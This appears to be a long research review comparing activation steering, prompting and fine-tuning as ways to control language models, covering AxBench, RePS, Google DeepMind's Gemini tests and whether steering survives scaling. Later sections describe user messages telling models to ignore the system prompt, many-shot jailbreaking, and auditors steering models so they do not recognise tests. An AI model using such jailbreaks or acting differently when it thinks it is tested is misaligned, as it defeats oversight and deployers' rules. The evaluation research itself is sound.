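By early 2024, Panickssery, Turner and colleagues had steered Llama 2 models with up to 13 billion weights, and Turner reported that the steering vectors worked much better than expected. Turner was helping to start an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, planned to test steering on its large internal models, and hoped that developers would add it to their standard safety methods. In an online discussion a few weeks later, Turner predicted that if the results held up, steering vectors would "become best practice". Turner compared them to key-value caching, which practically every company that runs large language models uses to avoid repeating calculations for text a model has already processed.

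Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had already explained why steering might not matter so much. One objection concerned the claim that steering saves space in the prompt. A developer can get the same saving from *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would behave with it. If $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is a user's message and $\Phi$ is the new set of weights, training looks for the weights that minimise

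$$\sum_x \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid c, x) \,\|\, P_\Phi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The broadband company could run the original model with its line forbidding compliments, then train a copy to give the same replies without the line. Turner and colleagues considered this method, called distillation, in 2023 and answered that it takes more effort, time and computing power than making a vector. The extra work matters much less for a chatbot that will use the result in millions of conversations than for a quick experiment.

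A second objection concerned the number of examples each method needs. Greenblatt agreed that steering sometimes changes a model's behaviour more than ordinary fine-tuning does when only a few examples are available, but thought developers could probably get the same advantage from a different training method, such as having the model compare good and bad replies in pairs. Greenblatt also expected commercial and academic competition to produce training methods that need far fewer examples, whether or not anyone worked on steering.

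Greenblatt then made a testable forecast. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a large set of excellent replies, then applies well-tuned reinforcement learning that rewards whatever the developer wants. Greenblatt would be "pretty surprised" if steering then improved the result further, unless it used information that the training had lacked.

Turner predicted that steering would become best practice, and Greenblatt asked what exactly would improve. Training with continual human feedback already produces behaviour that looks very good to the people grading it, so another method would have to fix one of its weaknesses. One is that training can only reward good behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and another is that human graders make mistakes, especially on hard questions. Steering would help if it needed so few examples that experts could check each one carefully, or if a steering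 vector made from easy cases also worked on cases too hard for people to grade.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about situations where good examples are scarce. Greenblatt suggested that steering might be valuable when a company catches its model doing something terrible and has to correct it from a handful of examples before redeploying it. If steering were used mainly in such cases, its share of deployments would be small, but it could still matter a great deal.

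Turner's forecast has no deadline and depends on results holding up, so it hasn't strictly failed. But it is far from coming true, because steering is not nearly as widely used as key-value caching. Almost three years later, the leading AI companies don't offer steering to customers, and some researchers expect it to stop working altogether on more capable models.

A company could steer its models without telling anyone. In the Manifold market *Does Claude 3.5 have control vector(s) to increase its capabilities?*, traders put the chance that Anthropic was doing this at 15%. To count, at least one Claude 3.5 model had to run by default with a feature turned up, as in Golden Gate Claude, to make the model more capable or reliable. Play-money traders without inside information can't settle the matter, but their estimate suggests that most of them did not expect secret steering.

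### Does steering add anything to fine-tuning?

Turner and Greenblatt had also disagreed about sycophancy. Turner welcomed early results in which steering made one of Meta's Llama 2 models less sycophantic. Greenblatt guessed that Meta simply hadn't trained the model against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would get rid of the problem. Turner was confident that steering would add to whatever fine-tuning achieved.

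Panickssery, Turner and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat. They started with multiple-choice questions in which one answer was sycophantic, and used them to make a steering vector for layer 15. They then used the same questions to fine-tune layer 15 alone, training one version of the model to choose the sycophantic answers and another to avoid them. Both versions gave the intended kind of answer to more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions. Finally, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress, and had Claude 2 judge which replies were sycophantic:

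| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned towards sycophancy** | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| **Not fine-tuned** | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| **Fine-tuned against sycophancy** | 2% | 2% | 10% |

When the aim was to increase sycophancy, fine-tuning alone added 4.5 percentage points and steering alone added 14. Together they added 24.5, more than the sum of 18.5. Turner warned against generalising from a single result, and expected the combined effect usually to be slightly less than the sum.

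However, developers want to reduce sycophancy, and the test could not settle the dispute for reductions. The untouched model was sycophantic in only 8% of its replies. Steering alone cut this to 1% and fine-tuning alone to 2%, so their effects could not have added up fully, because that would have required a drop of 13 points. The combination left 2%, the same as fine-tuning alone, and differences between 1% and 2% are too small to interpret.

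One commenter on the results concluded that Greenblatt had been right, because fine-tuning had practically eliminated sycophancy and adding steering had no measurable effect. Turner replied that the prediction had been about whether the effects of the two methods add up, which these questions could not test, and offered to repeat the test on harder ones. Turner also accepted that Greenblatt's original comment had only been about reducing sycophancy. The result fits Greenblatt's guess that training would be enough, but steering alone was also enough, so a developer with this particular problem could have used either one.

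The bottom-right figure avoids the problem that the sycophancy rate has little room to fall. When the vector pushed the model towards sycophancy, fine-tuning against sycophancy cut the rate from 22% to 10%, close to the untouched model's 8%. So the two methods can largely cancel each other out when they conflict. This is evidence about precedence, but it doesn't show that a developer who has already trained against sycophancy would gain from also steering against it.

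Turner theorized that the effects might add up because fine-tuning gains little more from the examples once the model is almost certain to pick the right letter. A steering vector comes from comparing the model's activations when it gives each answer, and these can still differ after the model has learned which letter to choose. The vector could therefore extract more from the same examples. Greenblatt questioned the comparison because someone who wanted less sycophantic prose would fine-tune on prose, whereas this test trained the model on single letters and measured how well that training carried over.

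The same study offers even less evidence about whether steering adds to prompting. The researchers put a few sample answers in the prompt, and the supposedly non-sycophantic samples seemed to make the 13-billion-weight model slightly more sycophantic. Panickssery agreed with a critic that this was an unfair test of prompting. Nobody had designed the samples to reduce sycophancy, and the system prompt told the model to be honest in every condition, even those meant to make it sycophantic. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic would have been a better comparison.

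### Later arguments for steering in products

Panickssery expressed more doubts about steering in 2025. She wrote that discussions of it now made her "slightly cringe" because adjusting a trained model by hand seemed naive. AI researchers often cite the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat clever hand-made ones. By that reasoning, a developer who dislikes how a model behaves should find better training data or change what the training rewards.

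But Panickssery also saw a good reason to keep working on control through a model's internals, including in products. A model develops a rich set of its own concepts during training, and some changes may be easiest to express in those concepts. A developer might recognise the quality they want in a model's replies but be unable to describe it in a prompt or collect examples that isolate it. If one of the model's concepts matches that quality, strengthening that concept would be the most direct way to get it. She had in mind both safety, such as making a model truthful, and style.

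A reader pointed out that this argument applies better to sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find the model's own concepts, than to vectors made from contrasting texts. With contrasting texts, a person chooses the concept and writes examples of it, much as they would for fine-tuning. Panickssery partly agreed, but thought such vectors might still come closer to the model's natural concepts than fine-tuning on the same texts would, because a single vector has far fewer numbers to adjust. She wanted to check for newer research.

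Panickssery gave no probability or date, so her forecast cannot be scored for accuracy. Goodfire's feature-steering product came closest to a commercial trial, and its withdrawal is weak evidence against her argument.

Ostermann and colleagues went further in April 2026 and called for steering to become "a first-class design option" alongside fine-tuning and prompting. They proposed using fine-tuning for permanent changes that should apply everywhere, prompting for quick and exploratory changes to particular tasks, and steering for changes that are temporary or apply only under certain conditions. In the broadband company's case, training would make the chatbot polite, the system prompt would describe this month's tariffs, and a steering vector might switch on only when a customer is angry.

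Ostermann and colleagues make a recommendation rather than a prediction, and carrying it out would take a lot of work. They want researchers to test steering against prompting and fine-tuning on shared benchmarks. They want libraries of ready-made vectors and reliable recipes for choosing layers to replace today's custom code and manual tuning. They also want model developers to document which layers respond well to steering, and universities to teach steering as a standard method.

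Ostermann and colleagues base their case for steering on earlier studies rather than new experiments, and they call their ratings of the methods "indicative rather than definitive". They rated prompting and fine-tuning on ease of use but found too little evidence to rate steering. That gap matters for predicting adoption, since the businesses in Pan and colleagues' study avoided fine-tuning largely because of the work involved. Ostermann and colleagues also warn that steering can't guarantee safe behaviour by itself, and recommend that developers combine it with monitoring and other checks.

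### Forecasts about prompting and fine-tuning

People were predicting the end of prompt engineering before ChatGPT was released. In September 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the investor Reid Hoffman that he didn't think people would still be doing prompt engineering in five years. He meant tricks such as adding a magic word that transforms the result, and he expected good ideas and knowing what you want to always matter.

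The five years end in September 2027. Altman's forecast looks reasonable if prompt engineering means finding magic words, because newer models follow plain instructions much better. It will almost certainly fail if the term means writing and testing detailed instructions. Three years in, people still wrote most of the system prompts in Pan and colleagues' survey, alone or with a model's help. Developers may soon leave more of this writing to models, but a prompt written by a model still controls behaviour through text. Prompting could therefore keep or increase its share of control even if prompt engineering disappeared as a human skill.

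Another forecast is that instructions and documents in the prompt will replace customer fine-tuning. OpenAI gave this as a reason for closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in 2026, though by then it thought the change had already happened. The evidence supports this forecast for most businesses. The main exceptions are specialist companies such as Cursor and Cognition, which train their models continuously. Goodfire's 2024 argument that steering would often make fine-tuning unnecessary has less support, since prompts seem to have replaced fine-tuning instead, at least among OpenAI's customers.

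These companies' methods resemble an early form of *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued that models' inability to do this was a major obstacle to replacing human workers. Employees become more useful over months as they notice their mistakes and learn how the organisation works, whereas a chatbot largely starts afresh in each conversation. Patel thought that rewriting the chatbot's system prompt was a poor substitute for this kind of learning. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do, in any white-collar work.

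The date in Patel's forecast is still years away, and if it comes true, its effect on the mix will depend on how models learn. If a model updated its weights after each day's work, fine-tuning would gain a large share of control, possibly through models that edit their own weights directly. If it kept written notes and read them at the start of each task, prompting would gain instead. Either method could let the broadband company's chatbot remember from experience that a certain router needs fifteen seconds to reset. Continual training at companies like Cursor is a step towards daily weight updates, but it improves a product for all its users at once, whereas notes can already hold what a model has learned about a single customer.

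## Which method changes behaviour most effectively in direct comparisons?

Prompting is usually the most effective method. When researchers try to get a small open-weight model to include a topic or style in its answers, a written instruction generally scores higher than fine-tuning or steering if the score also counts relevance and fluency. Steering comes closest to prompting when the goal is broad, and it can do better than prompting when the user's message pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. Researchers have tested fine-tuning less thoroughly than prompting or steering.

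### AxBench

Most later comparisons borrow their design from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The task is to make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while answering an unrelated request. *AXBENCH* took its concepts from the labels of a public set of sparse-autoencoder features for Google's Gemma 2 models. It used 500 labels for each of four tests, which covered two layers in each of two models, one with 2 billion weights (2B) and one with 9 billion (9B).

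For each concept, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 72 answers that included it, and added 72 ordinary answers from the model under test. Steering methods could learn from both sets, while fine-tuning used only the answers with the concept. For prompting, the researchers placed an instruction about the concept, written by a language model, before each request. They tested each method on ten everyday requests per concept, with replies of up to 128 tokens. They tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best one on half of the requests and scored it on the other half.

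A language model graded every reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it related to the request ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0. Suppose a broadband customer asks how to reset a router and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge:

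| Reply | $C$ | $I$ | $F$ | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent paragraph about the bridge, with nothing about the router | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Mostly about the bridge, with a passing mention of the reset button | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Correct instructions, with no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Correct instructions that compare the router's red light to the bridge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

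An ordinary average would give 1.33 to a reply that is useless to the customer. The harmonic mean gives it nothing.

Averaging the two layers for each model gives these results:

| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
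| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Any reply that avoids a zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.24 means that at least 76% of the replies steered by difference-in-means failed completely on at least one criterion. Even prompting failed on more than a quarter of the smaller model's replies. Every steering method made replies less relevant to the request as its strength increased.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues rank prompting first and fine-tuning second, but second place depends on how one classifies LoReFT. Although they count it as fine-tuning, it trains a small edit to the activations and leaves the weights frozen, which fits Ostermann and colleagues' description of trained steering. If LoReFT is steering, then steering takes second place, because LoReFT outscored both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It beat LoRA on both models, but Wu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on only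 one model and 20 of the 500 concepts. AxBench is therefore good evidence that prompting beat the other methods on the 9B model, but weak evidence about whether fine-tuning or steering comes second.

The sparse autoencoder's score partly reflects bad labels. Turning up a feature that software has mislabelled won't produce the concept on the label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features of the 9B model by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate strength for each feature. For several of the forums they used, steering then scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still scored higher. They also found replies that plainly matched the concept but got a 0 from the grading model, so AxBench's scores contain some error.

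### RePS and better-trained vectors

Wu, Yu and colleagues, four of whom had helped create AxBench, tried to improve steering in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). They suspected that the training objective was limiting it. The best trained vectors in AxBench had been trained mainly to make the example answers more probable, whereas chat models are also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Cao and colleagues had trained vectors on comparisons in 2024 with a method called BiPO, but it discouraged large departures from the original model's behaviour, and its vectors scored only about 0.2 on AxBench's tests. The new method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), also uses comparisons but does not discourage such departures.

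Each request $x$ comes with an answer $y^c$ that includes the concept and an answer $y$ that doesn't. With the vector $v$ added to the activations, training tries to increase

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log P_{+v}(y^c \mid x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|y|}\log P_{+v}(y \mid x)$$

The bars denote the number of tokens, and dividing by it keeps an answer's length from deciding the comparison. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unmodified model assigns $y^c$ a much lower probability than $y$, so training pushes hardest towards answers that the unmodified model would rarely give.

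RePS also trains the same vector to remove the concept. For a vector of length 1, it subtracts whatever part of the activation points in the vector's direction:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\, h \cdot v)\, v$$

In the broadband example, the activation $(4, 5)$ scored 6.4 on the flattery vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting $6.4 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(0.16, -0.12)$, which scores zero. With this change applied, training favours $y$ over $y^c$. Training also varies the steering strength at random so that the vector works across a range of strengths.

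The researchers tested RePS on AxBench's concepts and added two larger Gemma 3 models:

| Model and layer | Prompting | Vector, AxBench's objective | Vector, RePS | LoRA, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.793 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.631 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| 12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.950 |
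| 27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.982 |

On the smallest model, the RePS vector beat prompting at one layer, and LoRA trained with RePS beat prompting at both layers. Prompting was still clearly ahead on the other three models, though the best steering score at layer 20 of the 9B model rose from AxBench's 0.777 to 0.892. Scores for the 12B and 27B models aren't comparable with the rest, because those models could write up to 768 tokens per reply instead of 128.

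The new objective explains only part of the improvement. On the 27B model, the RePS vector scored 0.04 more than one trained with AxBench's objective. Both benefited from the random strengths and from a search over training settings, with 72 runs per method for each small model and 168 for each large one. AxBench's simplest trained vector had scored 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9B model. With these changes and the same kind of objective, a similar vector scored 0.788. A poor result for steering can therefore be due to poor tuning.

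Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, gave 23 methods the same 72 pairs of answers per concept and graded concept, relevance and fluency separately. These are some of their results for the 2B model, as changes from the untouched model on the 0 to 2 scale:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
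| Prompt from a fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, train a steering method called A-PSR to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. A-PSR added the most of the concept to the replies, and both kinds of fine-tuning also added more than prompting did. But the better prompt reduced relevance far less than any of them, so it would suit a business that needs its customers' questions answered, while A-PSR would suit someone who only wanted as much of the concept as possible. Yang and colleagues measured a wider set of side effects and found that no steering method, on either the 2B or the 9B model, beat this prompt on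 the concept without doing more damage overall.

### Removing a behaviour

The broadband company wants less flattery, so tests that remove a concept are closer to its problem than tests that add one, such as a bridge. Wu and colleagues ran a removal test with RePS. They rewrote everyday requests to draw out a concept, then tried to suppress it with either an instruction or a vector. They replaced the concept grade with 2 minus that grade, so that leaving the concept out scored well. Prompting scored higher than the vector on all four models. On the 27B model, it scored 1.258, compared with 1.031 for the RePS vector.

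The order changed when the user attacked the instruction. For this test the researchers used 20 rules of the kind that a system prompt might contain, and wrote user messages that explicitly told the model to ignore the system prompt. These are the scores for suppression:

| Defence | 12B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
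| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

A steering vector stays in place whatever the user writes, whereas a user's message can contradict an instruction. But on the 2B and 9B models, the vector outperformed the better-placed instruction at one layer and did worse than it at the other, so this protection depends on choosing the right layer.

The researchers also tried *many-shot jailbreaking* on the 12B model. This attack fills the prompt with question-and-answer pairs that break the rule, so that the model learns the pattern in context. The vector resisted the attack much better than an instruction placed before it, and about as well as one placed after it, although instructions placed after it tended to leak into the replies.

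These attacks are strong evidence that steering can take precedence over a user's text in Gemma models, but weaker evidence about commercial chatbots. OpenAI trains its models to rank a system prompt above a user's message, and the gap would probably be smaller in a model thoroughly trained to do this.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), all three kinds of steering also removed more toxicity than prompting or LoRA did, often by a wide margin. The paper tested four models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights on prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. LoRA and steering used similar amounts of training data, with 455 examples for LoRA and about 360 toxic and 380 harmless sentences for steering.

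This result seems to contradict the finding that prompting suppresses concepts best, but the tests differed in two ways that favoured steering. The users' prompts came from a collection designed to overcome a model's polite behaviour, so they were more like attacks than ordinary requests. The prompts meant to counter them also asked the model in general terms to be positive or harmless, whereas Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction for each concept. Macocco and colleagues accept that more sophisticated prompts might do better.

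Macocco and colleagues tested how well each method adds a concept to a model's replies, using 60 everyday concepts such as carrots, socks and golf, with 400 training sentences for each. As usual, prompting and LoRA did better than steering, producing replies that were both more relevant to the concept and more fluent. When steering worked, it often made the model repeat phrases such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

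Steering worked mainly on raw text predictors. On the versions trained to follow instructions, it added hardly any more of the concept than no intervention. That would be a serious problem for steering, because businesses nearly always use such versions. However, the settings may explain part of this failure, since studies that followed AxBench successfully steered instruction-trained models after searching for good steering strengths.

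### Broad goals and specific ones

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested whether the best method depends on how specific the goal is. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features, with goals at three levels of specificity. For personality, one broad goal is to express autonomy, a narrower one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest is to include the word "self-authored".

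The researchers tested three instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They wrote eight goals for each level of each subject, with 70 training examples and 30 test questions per goal. For steering, they chose the best strength on a few separate questions. A language model graded concept, relevance and fluency as in AxBench, but from 0 to 4. Averaging the harmonic means over the three models and three subjects gives:

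| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For the broadest goals, steering matched a prompt without examples, and on Gemma 2 9B it did better. There, difference-in-means scored 2.98 for features of language, against 2.72 for the prompt without examples and 2.60 for the one with examples. For exact wording, difference-in-means failed almost completely and RePS lost more than half its score, while prompting's score hardly changed.

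A likely reason is that a vector pushes a whole reply in one direction, and many different words lie roughly in that direction, whereas a prompt can state the exact word needed. On this evidence, the broadband company could reasonably consider steering for a less gushing tone, but it should use a prompt to make the chatbot quote the right complaints number.

AxBench took its concepts from sparse-autoencoder labels, which are often narrow, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains prompting's large lead on that benchmark. Prompting would have had a smaller lead on a benchmark made up only of broad goals. Xu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

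Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also found that the result depends on the goal. They built difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, each from 200 examples, and used a single layer throughout. Prompting consisted of a line such as "You are" followed by a description. GPT-4.1 then graded how strongly the replies showed the intended trait, from 0 to 100. Their methods section describes fine-tuning as a third approach, but they report no results for it. They give these averages for four of their five groups of behaviours:

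| Group | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A vector might make a model sound like a scientist without getting it to mention the discovery of radium, whereas naming Marie Curie in a prompt lets the model recall facts about her. Results were mixed for the fifth group, style and format. Steering reliably produced double spacing but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that exact requirements are hard to meet through steering.

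Steering's small leads in the top two rows don't show that it was the better method, because the trait grades ignore whether a reply answered the question. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 with steering, against about 79 and 82 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. These averages cover all the trials, which may include steering strengths that developers wouldn't use in practice. Even so, combining the scores with a harmonic mean, as AxBench does, could easily have put prompting ahead on personality as well.

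### Summaries, and using both methods at once

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) studied summarisation, which is closer to real work than writing a story that mentions carrots. They used prompts and difference-in-means vectors to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. They tested 13 open-weight models with up to 70 billion weights on chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

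On the smallest Llama model (1 billion weights), a neutral prompt produced news summaries with an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. On larger models, steering and prompting were about equally strong.

Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but steering at strengths above 2 made the models repeat words and invent facts that suited the requested sentiment.

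Combining prompting and steering worked best. On a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, a matching prompt and a vector at strength 0.5 moved sentiment about as far as the vector alone did at 1.5, so the combination gave strong control at strengths that did little harm. This supports Turner and colleagues' 2023 argument that steering would complement prompting, and it gives developers a better reason to try steering than any of the direct comparisons of the two. Braun and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it would have made the vector unnecessary.

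### Were the comparisons fair?

Most direct comparisons probably understate how well prompting works. AxBench used instructions that a language model had drafted from a template. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reproduced this procedure and reports an average length of 93 tokens. Nobody reworded the instructions after reading the replies, as the development teams in Pan and colleagues' study did, although the steering methods were tuned by searching over strengths, layers and training settings. Better prompts help. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the prompt written for each concept lost about a third as much relevance as the fixed template, and Xu and colleagues' prompts improved at every level when they included three examples.

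AxBench put fine-tuning at a different disadvantage by training on only 72 examples, which is very few for this method, and ignoring the answers without the concept. Yang and colleagues found that LoRA needed more of the available data than difference-in-means to get close to its best score, so fine-tuning might well have kept improving with a thousand examples. These experiments compare methods when few examples are available, which is where Greenblatt thought steering had its best chance. They don't test Greenblatt's forecast about steering a model after extensive fine-tuning.

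Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers have already trained these models to follow instructions. This matters for causal share, but not for a business choosing a method, because the model it uses comes with that training.

The models were also small and open, except in Google DeepMind's test on Gemini. Many of the results come from Gemma 2, which dates from 2024 and follows instructions much less reliably than current commercial models.

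Adding a requested concept to an unrelated answer is also an odd kind of control that few businesses want, and testing for it favours conspicuous interventions. Developers more often want a model to keep to a refund policy, stop flattering people or use a certain format while its other behaviour stays the same. SteerEval's goals and the suppression tests are closer to this. In those tests, prompting is well ahead on exact requirements and somewhat ahead on ordinary suppression, while steering has its clearest advantage against hostile users.

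Nearly all the tests also stop after a single reply. Xu and colleagues leave conversations with several turns, tool use and long contexts to future work. Researchers have started to apply steering to agents. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) uses it to keep cooperating models in their assigned roles, and *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) uses it to control tool use. But no published study appears to compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same long task. Small losses of relevance could matter much more on such a task. If an intervention spoiled one step in 20, and the errors were independent, an agent would complete a 20-step task without a spoiled step only about 36% of the time.

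## Does steering gain or lose ground as models become more capable?

So far, steering has lost ground to prompting, mainly because newer models make better use of their prompts. Some researchers also expect capable models to resist steering, but the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic was still changing the behaviour of its strongest models with steering vectors in 2026. Steering methods have improved, though usually not enough to match a good prompt.

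### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

The most informative test was at Google DeepMind, where Turner and colleagues tried steering Gemini, a leading commercial model. Turner and Kurzeja reported the results in January 2025. Panickssery and colleagues' averaging method had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that it didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5. The team therefore trained its vectors with BiPO, which learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

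The aim was to make Gemini more truthful. The team used TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which many people believe a wrong answer, in its multiple-choice form. It gave the same 256 questions to three methods: as worked examples in the prompt, as training data for LoRA and as training data for a steering vector. It then measured accuracy on other questions from the set. When Google updated Gemini 1.5, the team repeated the comparison:

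| Method | First Gemini 1.5 Flash | Updated Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| LoRA and steering vector | 93.3% | No better than LoRA |

The steering vector added 16 points on the first model and 17.6 after the update. But the gain from prompting rose from about 4 points to about 20, so steering went from leading by 12 points to trailing slightly.

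Steering also did worse on other measures after the update. A team within Google that wanted to use steering had strongly preferred a steered model to one with a system prompt, but after the update it strongly preferred the one with the system prompt. On the first Flash model, steering had raised accuracy by more than 10 points after one training step on one question. On the updated models, it produced no significant gain from one question, while LoRA gained 13 points from only 16 questions. Steering had also slightly improved the first model's free-form answers, but it slightly worsened the updated model's. The team confirmed this by rating pairs of answers without knowing which was steered.

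The team later concluded that the first Gemini 1.5 models had been poor at learning from examples in the prompt. Steering had made up for this weakness, which Google's next update removed. Turner publicly credited Greenblatt, whose scepticism about steering had predicted this outcome better than Turner's own views.

The team also came to doubt its datasets. Early on, the vector had seemed to improve performance on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, but the gain came from an error that had reversed the correct answers. The researchers judged the multiple-choice versions of both datasets to be low quality, and thought the vector might have picked up simple patterns in TruthfulQA's answers instead of making the model more truthful. With only 256 validation questions, they could rely only on differences of around 10 points or more. The final gap of 2 or 3 points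 between steering and prompting is therefore too small to be reliable. The 16-point rise in the prompted score is large enough, although the examples in the prompt may have taught Gemini the same simple patterns.

### The argument that steering may soon stop working

On Gemini, steering fell behind but still had a large effect. The 2026 essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* goes further, predicting that adding a single vector may soon fail altogether. The model recovers if the vector is too weak and becomes incoherent if it is too strong. Steering is useful only between these limits, and the essay argues that the gap between them may close as models become more capable.

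In earlier work with sparse-autoencoder features, Anthropic found that steering strengths between −5 and 5 on its scale left a model's abilities largely intact, while strengths outside that range significantly reduced them. The range was the same for every feature it tested.

To see whether the range depends on a model's size, Claude ran a test on Google's Gemma 3 models for the essay. The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a sentence saying what kind of bird a caracara (a type of falcon) is. At each of many steering strengths, Claude asked the model what type of bird a caracara is and recorded how often the answer contained "owl", as well as how well the model did on five simple Python problems.

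The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they called the caracara an owl and could still write code. The largest models had no such range, because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, one about Australian cities and one about planets, the range narrowed with size among the three smaller models.

This very small experiment used three questions, five coding problems and one family of models, and it tested the largest models only on the caracara question. The author presented it as a warning and called for better experiments.

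The author chose false facts because auditors use steering to stop a model from recognising a test, which seemed similar to making it believe something untrue. But false facts may be a special case. A large model probably stores a well-known fact redundantly across many layers, which would make it harder for one vector to override. The author thought this was the most likely reason steering was so difficult, and that a vague inference such as "this is a test" might be easier to change. It was still worrying that steering got harder as the models got larger.

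Other people replied that the test had used the crudest kind of steering, and that better methods might keep up as models improved. One of them had tested Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion weights, using a method that works through the structure of the weights, and had seen no clear limit. The author agreed that this was possible, but pointed out that safety would then depend on someone inventing a better steering method for each new generation of models.

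Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured the usable range more carefully. For each of seven behaviours, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, then tested that strength on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did, and raising the limit to 5 points added little. All four models had 7 or 8 billion weights, so the results can't show whether the usable range changes with size. Repeating the procedure on much larger models would test the essay's prediction far better than five coding problems.

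### Do larger models respond less to steering?

Studies that compare models of different sizes disagree. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered three Llama 2 models towards and away from refusing harmful requests. The largest change they could produce shrank as the models grew, and they fitted this curve to it:

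$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

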